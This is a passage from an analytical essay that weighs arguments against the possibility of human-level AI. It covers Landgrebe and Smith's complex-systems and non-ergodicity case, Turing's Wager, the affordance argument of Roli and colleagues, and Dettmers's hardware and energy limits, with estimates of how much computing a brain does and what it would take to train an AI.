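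Landgrebe and Smith argue that faster machines would not help, because the machines would still lack a model of human intelligence to run. They are strict materialists, so unlike Penrose they don't look for a special physical process in the brain. They accept that a complex system's behaviour would be computable if anyone knew its equations and starting state, so arguments about simulating physics don't persuade them. They also accept that partial models exist, such as language models, which get most syntax right. But they deny that anyone can model human intelligence as a whole.

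### Seven properties of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven properties that their book ascribes to complex systems:

- **Change.** Elements come and go, the system's boundaries shift, and new kinds of element or interaction can appear.
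- **Element-dependent interactions.** Different kinds of part affect one another in different ways, and a part can change its function. In a Newtonian system, by contrast, mass and velocity are all anyone needs to know.
- **Force overlay.** Several of the basic physical forces, typically all four, act at once.
- **Non-ergodicity.** Averaging over the states the system could be in does not predict the path it will take.
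- **Drivenness.** A steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- **Context-dependence.** The line between the system and its environment keeps moving.
- **Chaos.** Small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

Conversation has several of these properties. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts the impossibility argument and repeats the book's example of how long to pause before replying. The right pause at a memorial dinner differs from the right pause in an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and it changes again if the other person looks at a phone.

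Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that the book also describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. That comes close to making step 3 true by definition. The whole argument then depends on step 2, where Landgrebe and Smith need to show that intelligence requires a complex system, not just that the brain is one.

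Simon doubts the brain has all seven properties, since researchers disagree about how much chaos there is in a healthy brain. He also thinks software can have them. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours, and the resulting patterns can be extremely complicated. A neural network changes throughout its training and can get stuck in a mediocre solution that another training run would have avoided. A single run therefore need not resemble the average of all runs.

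Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs are still logic systems and only mimic some of the output of a complex system. They may be right about how to classify the programs, but whether a machine is an AGI depends on what it can do, so a logic system that mimicked enough of the output would qualify.

### A gamble with two averages

Non-ergodicity is at the centre of the 2026 paper. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity X that changes with time, this means

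lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over a single history as its length grows, and E[X] is the average over all histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle over time. They say this is no longer true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

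Their other example is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Someone who starts with $100 and plays twice has four equally likely results:

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | × 1.5 | $225 |
| × 1.5 | × 0.6 | $90 |
| × 0.6 | × 1.5 | $90 |
| × 0.6 | × 0.6 | $36 |

The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. Yet three of the four players lose money. Over a long game, a single player will have about as many good rounds as bad ones, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The player therefore typically loses about 5% per round, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949.

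The gap grows over time. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about $13,150, but a player with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few very lucky ones hold nearly all the money.

The example is a good warning against relying on averages, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes can't be modelled mathematically. A program of a few lines can simulate the gamble perfectly. The figure of 0.949 is a mathematical prediction about a non-ergodic process, and it correctly describes what happens to almost every player in the long run. A machine could also learn the rule by recording the factor by which wealth changed in each round, because it would soon find two factors that occur equally often.

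Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and say that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regular patterns. That is a reasonable caveat, but it means that non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model. They would need to show that intelligent behaviour has some other property that does, such as a lack of recurring patterns.

### From non-ergodicity to training data

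Landgrebe and Smith next apply the idea to machine learning. Developers train a model *f* by reducing its average error on *n* examples,

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ℓ(*f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a situation, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for giving a different one. If the model gets 20 of 1,000 fresh test examples wrong, its developers expect it to be wrong about 2% of the time in use. That estimate is justified only if the situations in use come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so future situations will always include some that were not in the training distribution. They conclude that good test results don't guarantee a similar error rate in use, and that nobody can collect an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

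However, a process can be non-ergodic without its future differing from its past in this way. Suppose someone draws one of two coins from a bag and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Averaged over many such draws, 50% of tosses are heads, but neither coin has that average in the long run, so the process is non-ergodic. Even so, after 20 tosses an observer will almost certainly know which coin it is and can predict later tosses with 90% accuracy. Conversely, a model trained only on summer weather will do badly in winter, even though the seasons repeat regularly. Landgrebe and Smith are right that changing conditions are a serious problem for machine learning, but that problem doesn't follow from non-ergodicity.

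Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, gives a better example of the problem. No amount of data from today's roads can fully prepare a driverless car, because the spread of such cars may change how everyone drives. Saba calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI, though he doesn't think it proves such AI impossible.

A self-driving car can drive well without a guarantee that it always will. Human drivers also learned under past road conditions, and nobody can guarantee how they will drive in the future. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to be reliable with the certainty of a mathematical proof. He replies that the cars should instead be compared with human drivers on the number of serious accidents. By that standard Waymo's taxis do well, despite their mistakes on freeways.

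The book makes a similar argument about language. Rapaport quotes its claim that it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. There are too many possible conversations to record. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> strings of 20 words, and if only one in 10<sup>40</sup> made sense, there would still be far more sensible sentences than people have ever uttered. But a learner can handle sentences it wasn't trained on. Even Pereira's simple statistical model could distinguish Chomsky's grammatical but nonsensical sentence from the ungrammatical version, though neither was in its training data.

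In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith still predicted that properly renewed tests would expose machines, because machines cannot handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.) This is literally false, since almost every long question typed into a chatbot is a new sequence, so they presumably mean situations that are new in kind. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026, a month after their paper, is some evidence against that claim too, because no training text contained such a proof. They could fairly answer that the rules of social life change, unlike those of mathematics. A test of their prediction should therefore use changing, open-ended human situations rather than more theorems.

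### Coping with surprises

People deal with a changing world, so either they have an adequate model of it or they manage without one. Simon gives the example of hurricanes, where people's best tools for coping are imperfect computer models. If using these models counts as coping, a machine can cope with a complex system without modelling it adequately. If it doesn't, people can't cope with hurricanes, so AGI doesn't have to.

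Chaos makes long forecasts unreliable, but an agent that can keep taking measurements rarely needs them. Suppose a robot is following a moving object, and its error about the object's position starts at 1 millimetre and doubles every second. If the robot takes no more measurements, the error passes 1 metre after 10 seconds and 1 kilometre after 20. If it measures the position every second, accurate to 1 millimetre, the error never exceeds 2 millimetres. Landgrebe and Smith argue that any approximation of a complex system must fail because it departs exponentially from reality, but that departure matters only to an agent that has to predict far ahead without checking.

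Rapaport argues that incomplete models are necessary as well as good enough. He cites the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that models must ignore most of the world, because anyone who took in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Rapaport also gives the example of a balloonist, who has no use for the position of every atom of gas in the balloon.

Landgrebe and Smith reply to Simon that their book never argued from coping in the way he describes, and that people don't cope by computing anything, because the brain is not a computer. They tell Rapaport that they don't require a perfect copy of the mind. They claim that nobody can model a complex system, even a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem without trial and error, at any useful level of exactness.

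Rapaport had some grounds for his reading, since he quotes a passage in which Landgrebe and Smith call "inexact predictions" insufficient for a machine that replaces people in complex natural settings. The revised claim creates a new difficulty. If any useful level of exactness is enough, weather forecasts are a counterexample, and so are the partial models that Landgrebe and Smith accept. If they require a much higher standard, they have to explain why a machine must meet it when people don't.

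In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. On their materialist account, then, a physical organ copes with novelty without a mathematical model of its surroundings. A machine might do the same. To rule that out, they must argue that engineers could build such a machine only by first modelling the brain.

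### Predicting a brain and building a mind

Simon again uses hurricanes to distinguish predicting what a particular system will do from making another system of the same kind. Forecasters may never be able to predict to the minute when a storm now at sea will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who wants to upload a copy of their own mind may need a model that accurately predicts that particular mind. An AGI has to be intelligent, but it doesn't have to reproduce any particular mind, so a model of the general kind is enough.

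Turing made much the same point in 1950 about the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities instead of digits. He conceded that a digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer if asked for the value of π. But the computer could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

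People also build things whose behaviour they can't model. Saba mentions LISP programs that rewrite themselves as they run. No general method can predict what such programs will do, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem, but ordinary computers can run them. Landgrebe and Smith have themselves remarked that there is no mathematical model of how friction on a tyre slows a car, yet manufacturers still make and test tyres. Similarly, developers train and test neural networks without first writing down a model of intelligence.

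Turing also suggested this method. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain contained "so little mechanism" that a programmer could easily imitate it. Although that was probably too optimistic, the proposal shows where step 1 goes wrong. A trained network is a mathematical model in the sense that it is a very long formula, but it doesn't have to be a model of the brain.

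In the second edition of the book, Landgrebe and Smith add a reply of sorts. They argue that no relevant training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the skills that people use without being conscious of them. People can't write down how they keep their balance or catch a ball, but a learning machine can collect its own data by trying things and observing the results, as AlphaZero did with chess. Trial and error is slower and riskier with a physical body than on a chessboard, so the lack of data is a real obstacle for robots. It is less of an obstacle to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, since they leave out physical skills.

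### Turing's Wager

Turing also discussed the impossibility of finding the laws that govern a mind, in reply to an argument based on the lack of rules for every occasion. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but no rule for when both appear at once. On this argument, people do not live by a complete set of rules and so cannot be machines. Turing agreed that nobody could write out such rules of conduct, but he distinguished them from the laws of nature that govern a person's body. People can discover those laws only by observation, and he knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

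He supported this with a challenge that writers now call Turing's Wager. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a 16-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number, and implied that even a thousand years would not be long enough. If each unit of storage held only a 0 or a 1, there would be about 10<sup>301</sup> possible contents to consider.

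Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, apply the challenge to neuroscience. They say modern researchers have two advantages over Turing's imagined observer. Brain scans and electrodes let them measure activity inside the system, as if the observer could check the voltages inside the Manchester computer, and supercomputers can test thousands of candidate equations a second. But they think neither advantage will make a complete mathematical description of the brain possible in the foreseeable future, a view close to Landgrebe and Smith's. There are far too many possibilities, and people have barely begun to propose equations for such things as morality or the ego.

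The wager nevertheless counts against the impossibility argument in two ways. First, as Thwaites and colleagues stress, it shows that modelling the brain is very time-consuming, not that it is impossible. Second, the system that no observer could predict was a digital computer running a short program. If an ordinary machine can be that unpredictable, our inability to predict people is no evidence that people are not machines, or that no machine could behave like a person. Turing had no trouble building his system, because writing a program is much easier than working out someone else's from its answers.

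### Practical and logical impossibility

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith claim a logical impossibility but support it only with practical difficulties. Their example of a mathematical impossibility is the proof about the halting problem, which covers every possible program. They give no comparable proof for complex systems, which they repeatedly describe as beyond any "known type" or "existing form" of mathematics. To prove that these systems can never be modelled, they would have to rule out future mathematics as well.

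In their book, Landgrebe and Smith allow that mathematicians will find new types of model, but they think modelling complex systems would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus. They cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either. Saba makes the same point when he remarks that "never" is a very long time.

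The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison fails because the laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, but no known law forbids intelligence in a physical system, and billions of people are examples of it.

Approximation has often succeeded where exact solutions were out of reach. Physicists have no practical way to solve the equations exactly for even three bodies attracting one another by gravity, but Simon observes that NASA's DART mission still steered a spacecraft into an asteroid. He accepts that good approximations often take a lot of resources, but he sees no proof that they are unavailable in principle. An asteroid is much simpler than a brain, so the example supports his caution about ruling out approximations more than it supports the possibility of AGI.

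Landgrebe and Smith seem to concede part of this in their 2026 paper. They write that a brain might be simulable in principle and that they are asserting the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". This claim about what people can achieve may be correct for complete models of individual brains. Yet in the same paper they call AGI impossible and state that no machine will ever achieve it. A practical difficulty can't support so strong a conclusion, particularly if engineers don't need such models.

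Rapaport compares the argument to claiming that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when people got there by rocket. He thinks the book's best points concern statistical learning on its own, which in 2023 he too expected to be insufficient, and he suggests combining it with older methods based on explicit rules. Fjelland places the book in the tradition of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued in 1972 that computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture. Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell later made a similar objection to Dreyfus, suggesting that he had described only the limits of rule-based programs that don't learn. Fjelland disagrees and thinks that Landgrebe and Smith have shown Dreyfus to be basically right.

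### How many uses does a screwdriver have?

A related argument starts from living things instead of mathematics. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that general intelligence requires the ability to notice new affordances. These are the opportunities and obstacles that the environment presents to an agent, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out. Their main example is a screwdriver, which is made for tightening screws but can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because new ones depend on what people want and what else is available.

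Nor does one use follow from another. An engine block can power a car, serve as the frame of a tractor, hold down papers or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone that it will open a coconut. From this Roli and colleagues argue as follows:

1. An algorithm works by deduction from categories and rules that its designers supplied, explicitly or not.
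2. It can combine these in new ways, but it can't find a property that they did not already contain.
3. Since nobody can list the uses of objects in advance, and the uses don't follow from one another, an algorithm can't discover truly new ones.
4. Organisms discover new uses all the time, so some of their behaviour is not computable.

They conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig", that is, improvise a repair from whatever is available. To show that a body would not help, they describe a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it could not determine that this property matters and that being able to push the block to the left does not. If the solution takes several steps, the robot cannot detect that it is getting closer, so it can succeed only by luck.

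The argument's weak point is its inference that no algorithm can find an object's uses because nobody can list them all. Nobody can list all the prime numbers either, but a program can test whether any given number is prime. Similarly, a machine with information about weight, hardness and shape could assess an object for a purpose that its designers never considered. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to crack a coconut with the block if it had the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as discovering a new affordance, because the answer was implicit in the facts the program already had. But a person who solves the problem probably relies on the same three facts, so by this standard the person wouldn't have discovered a new affordance either.

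Commenters on the forum LessWrong raise a similar objection in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*. One points out that learning systems are meant to work without a predefined list and are known for reaching their goals in ways nobody predicted. Another responds to the claim that an algorithm's outputs depend only on its inputs and not on any internal history, noting that a language model's gigabytes of learned numbers are such a history.

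Robots have already discovered some uses for objects on their own. *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020) presents an algorithm that rewards a robot for exploring. The robot discovered affordances that nobody had defined for it, starting with the easiest, and combined them to complete complex tasks with familiar and unfamiliar objects. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) describes a newer system that stores a list of affordances and adds to it when the list is inadequate. The system gives a model trained on images and text a picture of the object and a description of the task, and requests relevant uses. For example, the list might already include "movable" and "supportable", and the model might add "traversable".

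Roli and colleagues could say that neither system is really inventive, because the designers of the 2020 robot chose what to reward and the newer system draws on a model that learned the idea of traversability from people. Roli and colleagues anticipated such examples in 2022, when they argued that designers always set a learning program's criteria for success. But people also get criteria from nature and culture. Evolution made them hungry, and most of them learned about screwdrivers from someone else. The experiments are small and don't show human-level improvisation, but they do show that a machine need not have a fixed list of uses.

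Roli and colleagues hold that nothing is relevant to algorithms because they can't want anything, whereas organisms have something to gain or lose because they constantly rebuild and maintain themselves. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. *Naturalizing relevance realization* extends the argument to judging what matters in a situation, which an agent must do before it can apply any rules, and claims that no algorithm can fully capture this ability. Jaeger was still defending the idea in a July 2026 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*).

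This may describe a real difference between organisms and computers, and choosing a worthwhile problem is part of what a good scientist does. But a machine asked to stop a leak needs only to work out what is relevant to stopping it, not to want a dry ceiling. The argument also attributes the special ability to every organism, even bacteria, though in a much more limited form. Bacteria don't have general intelligence, so whatever separates them from computers is not enough to produce it, and nobody has shown that this difference is necessary for it.

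Roli and colleagues raise the objection that it may be impossible to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency by observation, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their theory of agency explains more than the alternative, including how organisms repair themselves. That is a reason to study organisms in their way, but an AGI sceptic needs to identify a task that the imitation would fail, and their reply doesn't do so.

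## The energy and hardware that human-level AI would need

An intelligent machine would need hardware and energy even if engineers could build it without first modelling the brain. Some sceptics accept that human-level AI is computable but expect chips, energy or money to run out before it is built. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) is the best-known recent version of this argument. Dettmers is a computer scientist known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware.

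### The cost of moving data

Dettmers argues that "computation is physical". A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can combine them. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed to combine numbers, but fetching has improved less because, by his account, the resources it takes grow with the square of the distance. A processor's small, nearby memory is therefore faster than its larger, more distant memory, even when both use the same technology. He argues that manufacturers could easily put far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but the memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough to keep them in use.

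Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which many AI companies now use, are an example of the problem. Each can do roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but can fetch only about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second from its main memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to perform about 300 operations on every byte it fetches. A language model writing for one user performs about one operation per byte, so those units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Companies avoid this by serving many users at once, so that each number fetched is used many times.

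Dettmers also thinks graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, have almost stopped improving. He dates their peak in performance per dollar to about 2018 and attributes later gains to features that can be added only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers saves a lot of computation but leaves little more to cut. He expects improvements in how chips are connected to run out in 2026 or 2027.

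That is too pessimistic, at least about energy. Blackwell does about five times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's V100, which came out in 2017 and already had special circuits for 16-bit numbers. But Dettmers's claim is about price, and a fivefold gain in about seven years is slow by the standards of computing.

### Diminishing returns

The other half of the argument is that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal step in a model's ability takes ten times as much computing as the last. Each step costs the same if computing becomes ten times cheaper between steps, but if prices stop falling, the fifth step costs 10,000 times as much as the first. In December 2025, Dettmers estimated that this kind of scaling could continue for one or perhaps two more years.

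Some evidence suggests diminishing returns from larger models. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls that OpenAI released a massive new model in February 2025, began to retire it two months later and shut it down in July. Lecture slides from Stanford show that a model with 14 billion parameters reached 98% of the accuracy of one with 32 billion, using a fifth of the energy.

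Progress with diminishing returns can still reach human-level ability. To show that AGI is out of reach, Dettmers would need to show that further progress becomes unaffordable before that point, and his essay gives no estimate of how much computing AGI requires. Much of the essay argues against the possibility of superintelligence that improves itself without limit, which is a stronger claim than the possibility of AGI.

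He also sets a higher bar for AGI than Hendrycks and colleagues, because he includes physical work. He argues that data from the physical world are too expensive to collect and that most unsolved robotics problems aren't worth solving. A reader of his blog suggested care for elderly people and dementia patients as a counterexample, which is a good one because the demand is obvious and a factory robot can't meet it.

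### Idle chips and better software

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and the cloud company Together AI, published a direct reply a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he made two main points about hardware:

- Leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and models in use often achieve less than 10%.
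- The models people were using had been trained on old hardware. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had barely begun to contribute.

The first point shows that there is limited room for improvement. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, and nobody expects to reach 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) estimates that the computing available for training has recently grown 3.6 times a year. At that pace, a fivefold gain equals about 15 months of growth. The low figure for models in use is also partly due to the memory problem that Dettmers describes, so better software can't remove all of the inefficiency.

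Events have supported Fu's second point. In September 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported Huang's statement that OpenAI's model Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Huang sells those chips, so his verdict shouldn't carry much weight, but the newest hardware was clearly being used for training by then. Dettmers's deadline for scaling is the end of 2027, so the prediction hasn't yet failed.

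The two men debated their essays on a podcast in January 2026 (Turck 2026, *The End of GPU Scaling?*). They agreed on more than their essays' titles suggest. Both thought AI agents were already very useful, and Fu said the agents had crossed a threshold even in writing specialised GPU code, which he considers especially hard.

Dettmers's own work is some of the best evidence that progress doesn't depend on hardware alone. In a post about building coding agents, Dettmers (2026) describes how he improved a small model's score on SWE-bench, a test in which a model has to fix bugs in real software, without needing a faster chip. At first the model solved almost none of the problems, and it kept miscopying the names of functions. When he added a search for the closest existing name, its score rose to 7%. Ensuring that it always closed its commands raised the score to 14%, and further repairs brought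 it to 24%, against 25% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time.

Software has also improved at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten reports that better methods have made each unit of training computation about three times as effective every year. Trask, in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, explains that there was so much waste to remove because companies racing to build more capable models had money and chips, so it made sense to reach the next milestone first and save computing later. These gains will shrink too as the waste disappears, but nobody knows how much is left.

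The reader who suggested care for elderly people also asked why Dettmers had ignored analogue hardware such as memristors, components that can store a number and calculate with it in the same place. Memristors would avoid much of the movement of data between memory and processor. They are unproven at this scale, so they weaken the claim that human-level AI will never arrive more than they support any particular date for it.

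### The least energy a bit can cost

Physics does set a minimum for one kind of operation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must release heat. Resetting a bit to 0 turns two possible starting states, 0 and 1, into one. This lowers the bit's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which requires an amount of heat

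*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, this is 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. That would pay for about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second.

Present chips use far more energy than this limit requires. A Blackwell processor uses roughly 1,200 watts, so each of its 16-bit operations takes about 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, or 170 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because multiplying two numbers involves many bits. If each operation needed 1,000 erasures, the chip would still use 170,000 times the minimum.

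Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle use less energy than the limit, although nobody has built a competitive machine of this kind. The limit therefore has almost no bearing on whether engineers can build AGI with existing chips.

### How much computing a brain does

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers in a standard computer format. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what a brain does. He wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

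His most detailed method counts signals between nerve cells:

1. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to each other.
2. An average cell fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals through synapses each second.
3. Reproducing the effect of one signal takes perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP.
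4. The total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second.

Carlsmith argues that learning and the brain's other signalling processes probably don't change this range much. He checked the range with three other methods. The first takes the computing power needed to do the job of a part of the brain that computers can already match, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The second uses Landauer's limit to derive a maximum from the brain's energy supply. The third starts from how much information the brain's cells can send one another, which he explored with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is unlikely to be needed.

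Estimates differ widely mainly because nobody knows which details of the brain a simulation must include. If a synapse only multiplies a signal by a number, one FLOP per signal is enough. If the branches of each cell perform their own calculations, or individual molecules matter, the computation required rises by many orders of magnitude. In an earlier essay, Dettmers included much more of this detail and estimated about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second.

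Landauer's limit makes that figure look doubtful as a measure of the brain's own computing, because 20 watts would allow the brain only seven bit erasures per operation. Simulating every physical detail of the brain might still take that many operations, but an AGI doesn't need to do that. A commenter discussing *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a reply to Dettmers's earlier essay, objects that Dettmers assumes there are no shortcuts. The brain had to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, so some of its complexity may come from those restrictions and contribute nothing to intelligence.

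Dettmers has replied elsewhere that the brain computes far more densely than silicon ever will, because a chip that dense would overheat. He may well be right. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs about 24 times as many operations per joule as a Blackwell processor. But a computer can fill a warehouse and use a river for cooling, so it doesn't need the brain's density to match its abilities.

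### Running a human-level system

The table compares three estimates of the brain's computing power with the hardware of 2026. It assumes that each processor runs at 20% of its peak speed and uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| FLOP a second | Processors needed | Power | Electricity per hour | Copies that 100,000 processors could run |
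|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 2 | 4 kilowatts | $0.40 | 50,000 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (top of his range from counting signals) | 200 | 400 kilowatts | $40 | 500 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> (Dettmers's earlier estimate) | 2 million | 4 gigawatts | $400,000 | None |

The chips would cost many times more than the electricity, and the first row leaves out memory. Storing one byte for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the main memory of more than 500 Blackwell processors. Dettmers is right to emphasize memory, because counting operations alone makes a brain-sized system look much cheaper than it would be. Still, 500 processors are a small fraction of a modern cluster, and many copies of the system could share the stored numbers.

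On the highest estimate, a human-level system would be physically possible in 2026 but extremely expensive. On the other two estimates, the hardware to run one already exists, and only the program is missing.

### Finding one

Finding the program takes computation beyond what is needed to run it. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 30 years. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell processors running at 20% of peak speed does that many in less than six hours, and 400 times as many in three months. So if an engineer had a learning method as good as a child's, computing power would not be the obstacle. However, evolution prepared the child's brain to learn, and engineers may need more computation to reproduce some of that preparation.

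In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI model. One anchor, a pessimistic bound based on evolution, was all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Tiny worms account for most of the total. About 10<sup>21</sup> are alive at any time, and if each performs 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP a second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt give the same total in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, while Astral Codex Ten puts it at 10<sup>45</sup>.

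The same cluster would need about 60 trillion years to perform 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Even at full speed, present chips would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth in almost 9,000 years. If AGI required this search, no foreseeable budget could cover it. Landauer's limit alone would not rule it out. At that limit, the whole search would take about half the energy humanity uses in a year if each operation erased one bit, or about 500 years' worth if each operation erased 1,000 bits.

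Ahuja and Schmidt checked the figure by starting from the energy Earth has received from the Sun. They converted it into computation, which gave at most 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain and at most 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP at the efficiency of the whole body. Their report is a draft, and the improvement is small relative to the size of the number.

There are much better reasons to think the bound is too high. Evolution selected animals for surviving and reproducing, and most of the calculation took place in worms that were never evolving toward intelligence. Mutations also occur regardless of whether they help, whereas training a neural network adjusts each number in a direction that reduces the error. Engineers can also start with what evolution and culture have already produced, including a vast amount of human writing.

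Ahuja and Schmidt note an objection by the forecaster Nuño Sempere that the estimate is too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. A reply in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* suggests that one graphics card per human-sized creature could provide a nearly photorealistic world, and that optimising the simulation might cut the computation a millionfold. Both numbers are guesses. But the objection matters only to someone who plans to rerun evolution, and no leading company is trying to do that.

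Cotra gave evolution only some of the weight in her forecast, which centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten judges that she was right about the growth of data centres but badly underestimated software progress, expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Changing one uncertain number moved the forecast by decades, which is a reason to distrust both dates.

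### Laws, trends and budgets

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* separates the limits on progress in software, chip technology and chip production. All three must eventually level off, and each could slow long before it reaches a physical limit. The relevant physical limits are Landauer's limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and the speed of light, which restricts how fast distant parts of a computer can communicate. Neither rules out a machine with human abilities, since the brain is subject to both.

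The slowdown in chips is an engineering trend. Epoch AI's older forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, predicted that GPU progress would stop between 2027 and 2035 because transistors would be too small to shrink further. This is the same direction Dettmers describes, with a somewhat later date. But the forecast applies to the current type of transistor, and Epoch AI made an exception for a fundamentally new technology.

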